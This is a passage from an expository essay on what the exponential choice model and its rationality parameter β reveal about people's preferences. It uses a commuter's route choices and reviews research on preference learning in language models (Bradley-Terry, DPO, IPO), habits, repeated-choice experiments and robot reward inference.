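| 10 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.05 | 2.94 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 1.85 | 0.005 | 5.29 |
| 1,000 | 0.043 | 3.10 | 0.0005 | 7.60 |

Both reward differences grow without limit, though the person's wants never change.

Choosing ε from the data doesn't solve the problem. In their experiments, Dudík and colleagues made the slack proportional to the feature's standard deviation in the sample, which is zero for someone who always does the same thing, so the infinite weight returns. (Their theory suggests using a slightly larger value than the sample variance, which would prevent this.) Another approach is to compute the solutions for every amount of slack and keep those that best predict fresh data. *The Maximum Entropy Relaxation Path* (Dubiner, Gavish and Singer, 2013) shows that a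 validation set can narrow the candidates to a small number. But a deterministic chooser does the same thing in the validation set, so the smallest slack always predicts best.

Slack also affects the trade-off between features. Suppose the observer fits the commuter's ten trips using both travel time and wetness, allowing the average time to be off by half a minute and the share of wet trips by 1 in 100. The fitted weights make getting wet as bad as 34 minutes of travel. Reducing the slack on wet trips to 1 in 1,000 raises this to 42 minutes. Reducing the slack on time to a tenth of a minute instead lowers it to 31. The commuter's choices show only that getting wet is worse than 20 minutes of travel.

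### Unanimous preferences in language models

Developers of language models face the same problem when they train on human comparisons. A rater sees two responses and picks the better one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, which is the exponential formula for two options, the probability of preferring y to y′ is

1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′)))).

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit the reward r to the comparisons and then train the language model to earn a high reward. They subtract a penalty, with strength τ, for moving away from a starting model π₀. The best policy is proportional to π₀(y) exp(r(y)/τ), the same form that Ortega and Braun derived for a person with habits.

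Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that if people always prefer y to y′, the Bradley-Terry model requires an infinite reward gap between them. The gap remains infinite when divided by the penalty strength τ, so the trained model never produces y′, however large τ is.

When developers ask people which response they prefer, the probability is the share of people who would prefer a given response. A probability of 100 percent therefore means that everyone agrees, possibly about something trivial. The data can also look unanimous when people disagree. If 80 percent of people prefer y and the developers ask three people at random, all three will choose y about half the time.

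Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues think the problem is worse for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model. In practice, a separate reward model tends to underfit, which happens to keep the gaps finite, and DPO loses this protection.

Their remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the reward with the probability that a response would be preferred to one drawn from a comparison distribution. A probability can't exceed 1, so the penalty can always counteract it. The table shows how likely the trained model is to give the better of two responses, if the starting model and the comparison distribution give them equal chances.

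| Penalty strength, τ | Bradley-Terry reward, 99% prefer it | Bradley-Terry reward, 100% prefer it | IPO, 100% prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.000 | 1 | 0.993 |
| 1 | 0.990 | 1 | 0.622 |
| 10 | 0.613 | 1 | 0.512 |

With a strong penalty, the last percentage point of agreement makes a very large difference under Bradley-Terry. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also trained both methods on three options, with one consistent comparison for each pair. DPO learned to always choose the winner at every penalty strength they tried, while IPO stayed closer to its starting point when the penalty was strong. These experiments used three or four options and no language model, so they confirm the mathematics but show little about how much the problem matters in practice.

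### What later work makes of the remedy

Later authors have largely accepted the diagnosis. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) applies it to mathematics, where one answer is right and the other wrong, so the preference is certain. Correct and incorrect solutions often share much of their text, so pushing the probability of the incorrect ones towards zero can make the model worse overall. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that the ideal log-odds are infinite for a certain preference. Their results on how well DPO can approximate people's preferences assume that no preference is certain, which excludes anyone like the commuter.

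Opinion on IPO is more divided. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) favours it because its preferences are bounded, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends it as more robust to wrong labels. But *POPri* (2025), which trains a language model to generate synthetic data from private sources, tried IPO to reduce overfitting. IPO did not seem to help and gave worse results, so the project kept DPO. This is only one application, but it shows that a bounded reward doesn't guarantee a better model.

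*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) objects that IPO aims for the same gap in every pair, which exaggerates small differences and shrinks large ones. This is correct for pairs with unanimous labels, but too strong when several people label each pair and disagree, because the opposing labels partly cancel. With two responses and an 80 percent preference for one, the target for the log-odds is 0.3/τ, compared with 0.5/τ when the labels are unanimous.

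The commuter's dry days show how little an observer can learn from a bounded reward about a person who never randomises. Suppose the observer scores each route by its chance of beating one drawn at random from the three, counting a tie as half a win. The scores are 0.833, 0.5 and 0.167. They would be the same if the routes took 20, 21 and 90 minutes, because they depend only on the ranking and on how often the observer draws each route. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) studies how such sampling affects IPO. If the observer draws the 20- and 30-minute routes 45 percent of the time each and the longest 10 percent, the scores become 0.775, 0.325 and 0.05. The gap between the two faster routes grows from 0.333 to 0.45, although the commuter's choices are the same.

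## What repeated choices by one person show

The commuter took the 20-minute route on all seven dry days. An observer who fits the formula counts these trips as seven pieces of evidence about what the commuter wants. But the commuter always chooses the same route in the same weather, and anyone who knew this could have predicted the last six trips from the first. How much the observer can learn from the repetitions depends on whether the probabilities describe the commuter's randomness or the observer's ignorance.

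### Two kinds of uncertainty in one prediction

Wolpert (2005), in *A Predictive Theory of Games*, uses separate symbols for a player's randomness and for the ignorance of a scientist who is trying to predict the player. The player's strategy, q, gives the probability of each move. Wolpert treats q as a physical fact about the player, which depends on such things as mood and the state of the brain, although nobody could measure it exactly. P(q | I) is the probability that the scientist, who has information I, gives to each possible strategy. The scientist's prediction of a move x is the average over strategies:

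P(x | I) = ∫ q(x) P(q | I) dq.

Very different beliefs can lead to the same prediction. One observer may be sure that the commuter chooses at random and takes the middle route on 29.2 percent of days. Another may be sure that the commuter always takes the same route, and think there is a 29.2 percent chance that it is the middle one. Both would give the middle route a probability of 0.292. For a deterministic chooser, q puts all its weight on one option, so all the uncertainty is the observer's.

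This works only if q refers to one set of circumstances, whereas Wolpert's q averages over a player's moods. The commuter's q is 0.7, 0 and 0.3 over all days, but 1, 0 and 0 on dry days.

Wolpert points out that the prediction can look irrational even if the scientist knows that every player is perfectly rational. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road in a country where everybody keeps to the same side, but the scientist doesn't know which side. The scientist gives each driver a 50 percent chance of keeping left. Anyone who mistook these figures for the drivers' strategies would expect a collision half the time, but the drivers never collide. The two drivers' moves are connected for the scientist, who can predict one driver's side after seeing the other's.

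One person's choices on different days can be connected in the same way. For two trips in the same circumstances, the observer calculates the probability of choices x₁ and x₂ by averaging q(x₁)q(x₂) over the possible strategies. The chance of two middle-route trips in a row is 0.292², or 0.085, if the commuter randomises with the formula's probabilities, and 0.292 if the commuter has a fixed but unknown habit, because the second trip is then certain to match the first.

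Statisticians call a series of choices exchangeable for an observer who thinks their order does not affect their probability. This is weaker than independence, which also requires that seeing some choices would not change the observer's prediction of the others. Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that an observer who regards an endless series as exchangeable must predict it as if averaging over an unknown q, as in Wolpert's formula. An observer can therefore ignore the order of the commuter's dry days without assuming that the commuter chooses afresh each morning.

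Maximising entropy does not settle which assumption is right. If the observer maximises it over single trips, the result contains nothing about how one trip relates to the next. Maximising it over whole diaries with an expected average of 26 minutes makes the days independent, because the constraint doesn't connect them. The observer would then learn nothing from experience, and after a hundred trips without the middle route would still give it a probability of 0.292 for tomorrow. Anyone who thinks people have habits has information that this calculation omits.

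Wolpert therefore needs an assumption about how random players are. The 2012 derivation with Harré and others gives each player a single exponential strategy, but the 2005 theory assigns a probability to every strategy, starting from a prior that favours those with high entropy. The prior can be set to favour them more or less strongly, which affects how much a scientist learns from seeing a player repeat a move.

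### Ten identical choices

Suppose someone picks option A over option B ten times in identical circumstances. The observer wants to know whether A's reward is 1 higher or 1 lower than B's. With β = 1, the formula gives A a probability of 0.731 if its reward is higher and 0.269 if it is lower. The ratio of these is e, so a single choice of A favours the higher reward by about 2.7 to 1.

Suppose the observer starts with even odds. If the choices are independent, the observer multiplies the ten ratios, and the odds that A has the higher reward become e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1. The observer is then 99.995 percent sure that A has the higher reward. Suppose instead that the person has a fixed habit, and that the observer gives a habit of choosing A the same probabilities, 0.731 if A has the higher reward and 0.269 if B does. The first choice reveals the habit and raises the odds to 2.7 to 1. The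 other nine choices are then certain whichever reward is higher, so they leave the odds unchanged, and the observer ends up 73 percent sure.

The observer may not know whether the person has a fixed habit or chooses independently each time. The table gives the odds after ten choices of A for several initial probabilities of a habit.

| Initial probability of a fixed habit | Odds that A has the higher reward |
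|---|---|
| 0 | 22,026 to 1 |
| 1% | 19 to 1 |
| 10% | 4.2 to 1 |
| 100% | 2.7 to 1 |

Allowing even a one percent chance that the person is choosing from habit removes nearly all of the apparent evidence. Someone who chooses A 73 percent of the time, independently on each occasion, has only a 4 percent chance of choosing it ten times in a row. Ten identical choices therefore make a habit much more likely than it seemed at the start.

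Maximum likelihood multiplies the probabilities of the observed choices. When the circumstances are identical, this assumes that the behavioural reading is right and that the person chooses afresh each time. Multiplying can also be right for a deterministic chooser if hidden circumstances vary independently from one choice to the next. For example, an observer who cannot see the weather may treat the commuter's trips as independent if the chance of rain does not depend on the previous days' weather. If dry weather comes in spells, ten fast trips in a row may reflect one dry spell and provide little more evidence than one trip.

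Multiplying the probabilities of the individual choices is also right for ten people who each have a fixed habit, provided they want the same things and formed their habits separately. Ten people each choosing A once can therefore be much better evidence of what they want than one person choosing A ten times.

Counting a habit only once would also change the results for the deterministic chooser in the previous section, whose inferred reward difference kept growing as the record got longer. With a fixed prior, the difference would stop growing, because only one choice would be informative, whether the record contained ten or a thousand.

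### Applying the exponential to habits

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, built a model in which people's errors persist. In their opening example, a person can walk to work by route A, B or C, and takes A four days in a row even though B is the best. Their model predicts A on the fifth day, whereas an observer who already knows the reward and applies the exponential formula to each trip would still confidently predict B, because the earlier trips don't change that prediction.

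It applies the exponential to whole policies instead of single trips:

p(π) ∝ exp(β J(π)).

Here π is a policy and J(π) is its expected total reward, with later rewards discounted. The observer starts with this distribution, updates it by Bayes' rule after each action and averages over the policies that remain plausible. This is Wolpert's formula with a particular choice of P(q | I).

The persistence comes from how common Laidlaw and Dragan assume different policies are before accounting for reward, not from the exponential. They use a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities, whose parameter α determines how consistent people are. With three equally good routes and α = 0.2, the value they use in most of their experiments, the commuter repeats the first day's route with a probability of 0.75. After four days on the same route, the probability of taking it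 on the fifth is 0.91. With α = 1, the two probabilities are 0.5 and 0.71, and with a very large α, both are close to one third.

Applying the exponential to policies instead of single trips also makes lasting mistakes much less probable than single ones. If the commuter's future trips together count for as much as ten trips today, always taking the 30-minute route wastes 100 minutes compared with always taking the 20-minute one. With β at 0.064 per minute, always taking the slower route is only exp(−6.4), or 0.0017, times as probable as always taking the faster one, whereas the ratio for a single trip is 0.527.

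In the ten-choice example, if people choose habits according to the total reward from all ten choices, with β still at 1, the odds are again e¹⁰, even though the person never randomises. All of the evidence still comes from the first choice. So the figure of 2.7 to 1 depends on assuming that people are no more careful about forming a habit than about making a single choice.

### Predicting people in a cooking game

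Laidlaw and Dragan tested their model on three-minute recordings, taken from an earlier study, of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The model predicted each player's next action from the game so far, in three kitchen layouts. To build it, Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network to produce a wide range of policies, simulated games played by 50,000 of them, and trained another network to predict the actions in those games. They needed to know the game's reward to do this, but didn't need any recordings of human play.

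They compared the policy model with the exponential formula applied separately to each action, with a model of optimal play, and with behaviour cloning, which learns to imitate people from recordings of other human games. The exponential formula and the optimal-play model predicted people's actions no better than random guessing in any of the kitchens. The policy model did almost as well as behaviour cloning. It also did better with α = 0.2 than with α = 1, which supports the assumption that players are consistent.

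However, most of the recorded actions were "stay", in which the player did nothing. A version of the policy model with no information about the reward also seemed to predict well, mostly because it had learned to predict "stay". When Laidlaw and Dragan removed these actions, that version did poorly and the exponential formula improved, although the full policy model and behaviour cloning still outperformed it. So part of the exponential formula's failure came from failing to predict how often people stand still.

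Caution is also warranted because Laidlaw and Dragan did not fit β to the players. They used β = 10 for both models because the simulated players earned almost no reward with a lower value. A different β might have improved the exponential formula's predictions, but that model still could not have learned from a player's earlier actions.

They also trained artificial partners to cooperate with people, and tested them with a simulated player that imitated human games. Partners trained with the policy model generally did better than those trained with the exponential formula. But giving the partners a memory of the other player's actions made little difference, which is surprising if people's persistent errors are so important. Laidlaw and Dragan suggest that partners with a memory may be harder to train. They leave open whether their model would infer rewards more accurately, since the reward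 in these experiments was known from the start.

*AssistanceZero* (2025), a study of artificial assistants in a game like Minecraft, has since found similar problems with the exponential formula. It used recordings of five people building houses in 18 sessions. One of its models approximated the formula by training for reward with an entropy bonus. That model's average log loss on the actions of people building alone was 12.23, compared with 1.89 for the best imitation model. If the logarithms are natural, 12.23 is worse than the loss of 9.9 from spreading probability evenly over 20,000 actions, roughly the number the game allows.

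Much of this failure arose because the model was far too good at the task, which had nothing to do with independence. After three minutes it had completed 79 percent of a house on average, compared with 25 percent for the human subjects. But the study also found that an imitation model with a memory of earlier actions predicted people better than one that saw only the current state. It suggests that memory helps partly because earlier actions indicate how skilled a player is. This would be expected if q differs between people and stays fairly stable within a session, although five people are too few to show how general the result is.

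*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) replaces policies with short computer programs. A language model writes programs that could explain what somebody has done, and Bayesian inference estimates which is most likely. A program can directly express the commuter's rule of taking the sheltered route when it rains. The method predicted behaviour well in simple grid worlds and a simulation of household robots, including behaviour that did not come from a known program.

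People may also change their policies. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that Laidlaw and Dragan, like others who model human error, assume a fixed policy. The paper instead models a person who is still learning. A commuter who has just moved to the city might try all three routes before settling on one. The order of the trips would then matter, so the observer should not treat early and late trips as exchangeable.

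### Asking people the same question again

Economists have studied repeated choices more directly, by asking people the same question several times. In one of the earliest experiments, reported in *An Experimental Measurement of Utility* (1951), Mosteller and Nogee offered people small bets over about four months. Nine Harvard undergraduates and five members of the Massachusetts National Guard completed the experiment. Each received a dollar at the start of every hour to gamble with. If someone accepted a bet about half the time, Mosteller and Nogee treated that person as indifferent between accepting and refusing it, and used these points to estimate how much people valued different sums of money. The method assumes that a person's probability of accepting a bet stays the same over many repetitions.

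Hey and Orme (1994), in *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, asked people the same 100 questions on two occasions. Each question was a choice between two risky options, and they used the answers to compare several theories of how people value such options. A design like this can show that somebody changed an answer, but not why. The person may have been in a different mood, noticed something new or answered carelessly.

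Agranov and Ortoleva (2017), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, tried to rule out some of these explanations by telling people that a question was about to be repeated. Their subjects, 80 students in Los Angeles, chose between pairs of lotteries, each with four equally likely payments. In the first part of the experiment, ten questions each appeared three times in the same form, separated by other questions, and the subjects did not know about the repetition in advance. Later, seven of the questions appeared three times in a row, and the subjects knew this beforehand. At the end, the experimenters paid for one randomly chosen answer, so subjects had no reason to build a balanced portfolio of lotteries.

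In three "dominated" questions, one lottery never paid less than the other and paid more on some or all rolls of the die. In three "easy" questions, one lottery was clearly better, though not on every roll. In four "hard" questions, neither lottery was obviously better.

| Share of subjects who gave different answers | Repetitions far apart | Three in a row, announced |
|---|---|---|
| To at least one question | 90% | 71% |
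| To at least one dominated question | 6% | 0% |
| To at least one easy question | 3% | 6% |
| To a particular hard question | 39–51% | 33–48% |

The 90 percent figure makes people look more erratic than they were. On any one hard question, about half the subjects gave the same answer all three times. The switching rate averaged 46 percent when the repetitions were far apart. When three answers to a question with two options are not all the same, two of the three possible pairs differ, so two answers by the same person to the same hard question differed about 30 percent of the time.

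These answers are more consistent than they would be if everyone chose at random with the same probability. Agranov and Ortoleva chose the hard questions because subjects in a pilot experiment had split almost evenly on them. If the main subjects split the same way and each chose either lottery with probability one half, 75 percent would have switched at least once in three answers. The near-even split must therefore come largely from stable differences between people. An observer who fitted a single probability to the whole group would exaggerate how random each person was.

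### Is switching the same as randomising?

The subjects changed some of their answers even when they knew that the next question would be identical. Agranov and Ortoleva conclude that most of this switching was deliberate. They assume that people's tastes do not change between consecutive repetitions and that people do not think the question through again. The response times support the second assumption. When a hard question was repeated in a row, the median time was seven seconds for the first answer and two seconds for each of the next two answers, about as long as it takes to move the mouse and click.

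In a questionnaire at the end, 79 percent of the subjects who had switched during the announced repetitions said they had done so on purpose, and another 12 percent said they had changed their minds. Most of those who switched on purpose mentioned spreading their risk or similar reasons. These percentages exclude a few subjects whose answers the two coders classified differently.

Deliberate switching is not necessarily random, though. One subject explained that where no option was clearly better, they "would give each a try". Someone who always takes the safer lottery first and the riskier one second is a deterministic chooser following a fixed rule, like the commuter with the weather. The three questions are identical on the screen, but having already chosen the safer lottery is a relevant circumstance. Treating this person's answers as independent would be a mistake, as it would be with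 a habit, but in the opposite direction, because each choice makes the other lottery more likely next time.

The best evidence that some people want randomness itself comes from the first part of the experiment. When the ten questions came up once more, subjects could pay one token, worth five cents, to let a simulated coin choose between the lotteries. Twenty-nine percent did so at least once, mostly on hard questions. In *Ranges of Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2023) later let subjects randomise in a series of questions where one option stayed the same and the other gradually changed. Most subjects chose to randomise in most of the questions, over a wide range of values.

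The announced repetitions do not rule out every other explanation. Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that their data would fit a model in which people's tastes change randomly, even between consecutive questions they know are identical. A smaller group, 23 percent of subjects, switched only when the repetitions were far apart, which changing tastes or ordinary mistakes could explain. Another 6 percent never switched.

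People also switched when the stakes were higher and in choices other than lotteries. Agranov and Ortoleva asked separate groups one question each, three times in a row, and warned them that it would be repeated. Half of 26 students switched on a hard lottery question with ten times the usual stakes. In the other groups, 34 percent of 47 students switched when choosing between payments at different dates, and 42 percent of 57 students switched when deciding how to divide money between themselves and two other people.

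### Does the switching follow the exponential?

The exponential formula predicts that people switch more often when the options are closer in value. Many experiments have found this, including Mosteller and Nogee's. But Agranov and Ortoleva point out that in most of them, options close in value are also hard to compare. Their own questions separated the two, and difficulty of comparison explained the switching much better than difference in value did.

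We can calculate the size of the discrepancy from their published figures. Suppose everyone's reward is the expected number of tokens and everyone has the same β. In one hard question, the expected payments differ by 7.25 tokens, and 48 percent of subjects switched when the repetitions were far apart. The formula reproduces this rate if a person picks the better lottery 80 percent of the time, which requires β = 0.19 per token. The table applies the same β to other questions.

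| Lotteries (four equally likely payments, in tokens) | Difference in expected payment | Predicted to switch | Did switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17, 17, 18, 18 or a certain 17 | 0.5 | 75% | 6% |
| A certain 98 or a certain 103 | 5 | 60% | 0% |
| 10, 10, 90, 90 or 32, 45, 45, 56 (hard) | 5.5 | 58% | 45% |
| 23, 23, 30, 30 or 5, 5, 5, 31 (easy) | 15 | 15% | 3% |

Almost everyone consistently chose the lottery that offered a chance of one more token, though that chance was worth only half a token, or two and a half cents. The formula predicts nearly random choices when the difference is so small. Agranov and Ortoleva also estimated each subject's risk aversion from a separate investment task, but even after accounting for it, differences in expected utility could not explain why people switched on hard questions and not on the others.

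These results count against the combination of the exponential, expected utility and a single β for all the questions. The exponential on its own is much harder to test with this experiment, since no lottery appears in more than one of the ten questions. An observer who could give each of the 20 lotteries any reward could match almost any set of switching rates, though the rewards would be strange, with 103 tokens worth far more than 98. A proper test would offer the same lottery against several others, to see whether the odds multiply as the derivation from Luce's condition requires.

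If the commuter's routes differed only in travel time, choosing between 20 and 30 minutes would be like choosing between a certain 103 tokens and a certain 98, where nobody switched answers. Choosing between a fast route in the rain and a slow sheltered one is more like a hard question. Some commuters would probably vary their choice from one wet day to the next, while others would keep to one route.

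## What the rationality parameter measures

The β that an observer fits depends on the observer's records as well as on the commuter, so a higher β does not necessarily mean a steadier commuter. Suppose the commuter follows the weather rule and getting wet is as bad as 30 minutes of travel. Then, every day, one route is best, another is worse by the equivalent of 10 minutes, and the third is worse by 20. The commuter always takes the best one. The table gives the β that observers with different weather records would fit, with the reward measured in minutes.

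| Observer's weather record | Apparent waste per trip | Fitted β |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 minutes | 0.064 |
| One dry day in 10 listed as wet | 1 minute | 0.238 |
| One dry day in 100 listed as wet | 6 seconds | 0.461 |
| Correct | None | No finite value |

Each β makes the formula's average waste equal to the value in the middle column, so each is the right multiplier for the observer who fits it. The commuter is the same person following the same rule in every row, so the different values of β cannot all be a trait of the commuter.

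A careless commuter in a city where it never rains could also waste six minutes a trip, and would also get a β of 0.064. A low β may therefore mean that the chooser is careless or that the observer's features are poor. To find out which, the observer has to look for missing features. If adding the weather removes the apparent waste, the low β came from incomplete records. If the waste remains, the commuter may be careless, or the observer may have missed something else.

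### Confidence in the model

Some robotics researchers define the rationality coefficient, β, in terms of the observer's model rather than the person's randomness. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018), which is about robots that predict where a person will walk, renames the coefficient "model confidence", meaning how well the robot's model explains the person's movements. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), the robot estimates β together with the reward weights. When β is probably low, the robot can stop and ask what the person wants, or ignore the person's input.

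*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) applied the idea to real people. Twelve participants each pushed a robot arm carrying a cup, to change its height above the table, its distance from them or the angle of the cup. The robot did not learn from these corrections. Afterwards, the researchers calculated what β each push would have produced if the robot had known about different sets of features. As in the commuter's table, the push stays the same and only the observer's features change.

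*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) uses the estimate of β to decide when the robot should learn a new feature. The robot updates its reward weights as usual if β is above a threshold, but treats a lower value as a sign that a feature is missing and tries to learn one. This rule works when people are careful and the features are poor, but a clumsy push can also produce a low β, and the robot would then try to learn a feature that doesn't exist. In the cup experiment, the researchers knew what each push was for because they had told the participants what to correct, but a robot in someone's kitchen wouldn't have that information.

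### A second slow route

The two readings lead to different predictions when a route opens, as they do when one closes. Suppose the city opens a second 40-minute route. If θ stays at −0.064, the 20- and 30-minute routes have probabilities of 0.480 and 0.253, each slow route has 0.133, and the average trip takes 27.9 minutes. If the commuter's average instead stays at 26 minutes, the observer has to refit θ to −0.092, and the probabilities become 0.584, 0.232 and 0.092 for each slow route. With the reward still in minutes, β rises by 44 percent, so treating β as a measure of rationality would imply that the new slow route made the commuter more rational.

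Under the behavioural reading, θ again stays fixed, so the average rises. The epistemic reading requires a new average, but an observer with no new data might assume that the old one still holds.

That assumption could also come from a theory of behaviour. Wolpert and colleagues note that their derivation gives the same formula if a player's expected utility only has to be at least K, and that K can then represent the player's "aspiration level". A commuter who is content with an average of 26 minutes might keep that average when the roads change, and β would then have to change.

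Neither quantity is sure to carry over. The table compares both assumptions with the weather-rule commuter's real average after three changes to the roads.

| Change | Average if θ stays at −0.064 | Average if it stays the same | Weather-rule commuter's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second 40-minute route opens | 27.9 | 26 | 26 |
| The 20-minute route closes | 33.5 | Impossible | 33 |
| The 40-minute route closes | 23.5 | 26 | 20 |

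Keeping θ fixed works well when the 20-minute route closes, but only by luck. Keeping the average fixed works when the new route opens, because this commuter has no use for that route, but it fails after both closures. An observer who knew about the rain would predict all three cases correctly.

A commuter who really randomises may not keep the same θ either. If they think of the two slow roads as one, the average stays at 26 minutes with no change in β or the reward weights, and refitting θ to −0.092 would be a mistake. They may also find it harder to compare four routes than three, which would lower β.

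### Puzzles against the clock

The best way to show that β describes people is to keep the observer's information fixed and change something about the person's situation. Ortega and Stocker (2016) did this in *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time* with 30 people recruited online. Each puzzle showed six small patterns of black and white circles. The person had to colour three central circles so that every pattern matched them in at least one place, and only one of the eight possible answers worked. After 90 practice trials of ten seconds each, people did 285 trials that lasted 1.25, 2.5 or 5 seconds, without knowing beforehand how long they would have.

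Ortega and Stocker fitted Ortega and Braun's version of the formula for people with habits, and estimated the habits from how often each person gave each answer overall. They let the utilities of the answers differ between puzzles but not between time limits, and β differ between time limits but not between puzzles. They fixed the scale by setting β to 1 at a reference duration, so the results show only how β changes. β rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the time allowed, so each doubling of the time added about the same amount.

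This is much better evidence for a behavioural reading than the taxi drivers' routes, because the puzzles and the records were the same at every time limit. However, each person's β changed from trial to trial with the time allowed, so in this experiment it is not a fixed trait.

Including people's habits also improved the fit, reducing its average error from 0.0498 bits to 0.0347. When people were short of time, they tended to choose answers that had often been right before, whereas the plain formula predicts that all eight answers become equally likely as β approaches zero. Some of the improvement may come from the model's extra flexibility, since Ortega and Stocker took the habits from the same trials they were trying to explain.

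The good fit doesn't prove that people chose at random. Someone who solves the puzzle when there is enough time, and otherwise gives a habitual answer, would also shift gradually from habitual answers to solutions as the time limit grew. On each trial, this person's answer would depend only on whether they had finished.

### An expert or someone with different wants

β is harder to measure when the observer does not know what the person is trying to do. In *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations*, Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić (2020) try to infer β and the person's reward together. They define expertise as the ability to choose the actions that best serve one's own aims, and measure it by the temperature 1/β, which is higher for less expert people. They fix the scale of the reward by making its weights sum to one.

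Carreno-Medrano and colleagues first tested the method on simulated people who followed the exponential formula. When the method assumed the wrong level of expertise, the rewards it inferred led to behaviour with roughly a hundred times as much regret, a measure of how far behaviour falls short of the best possible. But they had deliberately taken the wrong level from a different group, for example by treating a novice as an expert. The simulations show that the method can recover β when people follow the formula, but an observer of real people can't assume that they do.

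They then used recordings of six people, each of whom had drawn up rules for a robot in a simulated warehouse and driven it to a target by remote control. The rules marked preferred roads, with a direction of travel, and areas the robot should not enter. Each person made only one recorded drive. The estimated temperatures ranged from 0.28 to 1.0, and the two people with the longest drives and the most breaches of their own rules had the highest values.

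Two of the other drivers show how fragile such estimates are.

| | User 02 | User 07 |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to the target | 130 | 132 |
| Steps against a road's direction | 15 | 15 |
| Steps in restricted areas | 0 | 0 |
| Steps on preferred roads | 110 | 98 |
| Changes of direction | 25 | 21 |
| Estimated temperature | 0.30 | 0.87 |

The drives look about equally good, but the method rated the second driver as far less expert because two explanations fitted user 07's drive. The driver could be an expert who didn't care about the preferred roads, or a novice who cared about them but not about the restricted areas. The 0.87 is an average over the possibilities the method included, so it may describe neither kind of driver well.

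More drives would help separate the two explanations, but not if the robot lacked a relevant feature. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues warn that poorly chosen features can also make the estimates of expertise inaccurate. With travel time as its only feature, their method would rate the weather-rule commuter as a poor driver, however many trips it recorded.

### Telling people what to want

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, avoid this problem with a calibration phase, in which they tell a person which reward to aim for and choose the β that makes the person's responses most probable. They then keep that β while inferring an unknown reward. They expected β to differ between types of feedback, since picking the better of two recorded paths may be much easier than demonstrating a good path.

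Seven people took part in the user study. Each person guided a marker across a grid of coloured tiles, where each colour had a stated value, and also compared pairs of paths. Everyone gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. The controls for the demonstrations were deliberately difficult. The marker moved six times a second and kept sliding in its last direction unless the person pressed a key.

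For each reward, Ghosal and colleagues fitted β to the person's responses for the other four and compared the results with the common default of β = 1. The fitted values improved inferences from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no clear difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), where people were already close to perfect. The benefit was most significant when the algorithm could choose which type of feedback to request (p = 0.0001), because β then also affected which questions it selected. In simulations, comparisons were more informative than demonstrations when β was low and less informative when it was high.

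People knew the values of all the tiles, so a missing feature is unlikely to explain a low β here. But the low β for demonstrations reflects the slippery controls as much as the people using them, and the same seven people would probably have had a higher β with a better interface. Seven participants are also too few to show much about how β varies from person to person.

The method also assumes that people pursue their own aims as reliably as they pursue a reward that somebody else has given them. Ghosal and colleagues admit that this kind of calibration may be difficult in some settings. A commuter told to minimise travel time could do so perfectly and get a very large β. An observer who then applied that β to the commuter's ordinary trips, still unaware of the rain, would be badly wrong.

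Overestimating β did more harm in the simulations than underestimating it, so Ghosal and colleagues recommend a low value when the right one is unknown. They prove that the probability of a person's mistake under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. If a commuter takes a route 10 minutes slower than the best one, that probability is at most 0.527 when β is 0.064, but at most 0.0017 when β is 0.64. An observer who assumes the higher value will look for another reward that makes the mistake seem sensible.

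In another proof, they claim that a low β does no harm when the chooser is perfect, because the true reward still explains the choices best. But the proof leaves out the denominator Z, which also depends on the reward. For the weather-rule commuter, at any finite β, a larger penalty for getting wet always fits the choices better, whatever the penalty's true size. The simulations therefore support the advice better than this proof does.

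### Does β stay the same?

An observer can reuse β only if it is stable across situations. For *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) collected 93,460 choices from 4,900 people in 2,416 simple games. In each game, two players chose between two moves, and a table gave the payments for every combination. Zhu and colleagues scored their models on a scale where random guessing gets 0 percent and a neural network trained on the same data gets 100 percent.

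A model that applied the exponential formula with the same noise in every game scored 82 percent. A similar model scored 96 percent when a network could set the noise separately for each game, including the noise that players expect from each other. People's choices were closer to the formula's best option in some games than in others, which a single β could not represent.

β can also vary from game to game because the model is wrong about what people want. If the model exaggerates how much a payment matters in some games, a lower β can compensate for the error. Zhu and colleagues therefore built an index of how complex each game was, based on the features that went with a low β, and compared it with other signs of difficulty. In an experiment with 500 more games, people took longer over games with a high index (a correlation of 0.23) and were less sure of their choices (0.24). These correlations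 are weak, but they suggest that at least part of the variation in β reflects how hard the games were.

Psychologists have tested whether a person's β is stable over time. For *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters*, Pike, Board and colleagues (2026) gave 548 people five tasks often used in mental health research, including learning which of four doors paid out, choosing between gambles and deciding whether a reward was worth some mental effort. Two weeks later, 115 of them did the tasks again. The models' parameters, which included β and others such as learning rates, mostly showed fair or better reliability between the two sessions. Reliability averaged 0.43 on a scale where 1 is perfect, or 0.64 when the researchers estimated the parameters for both sessions together.

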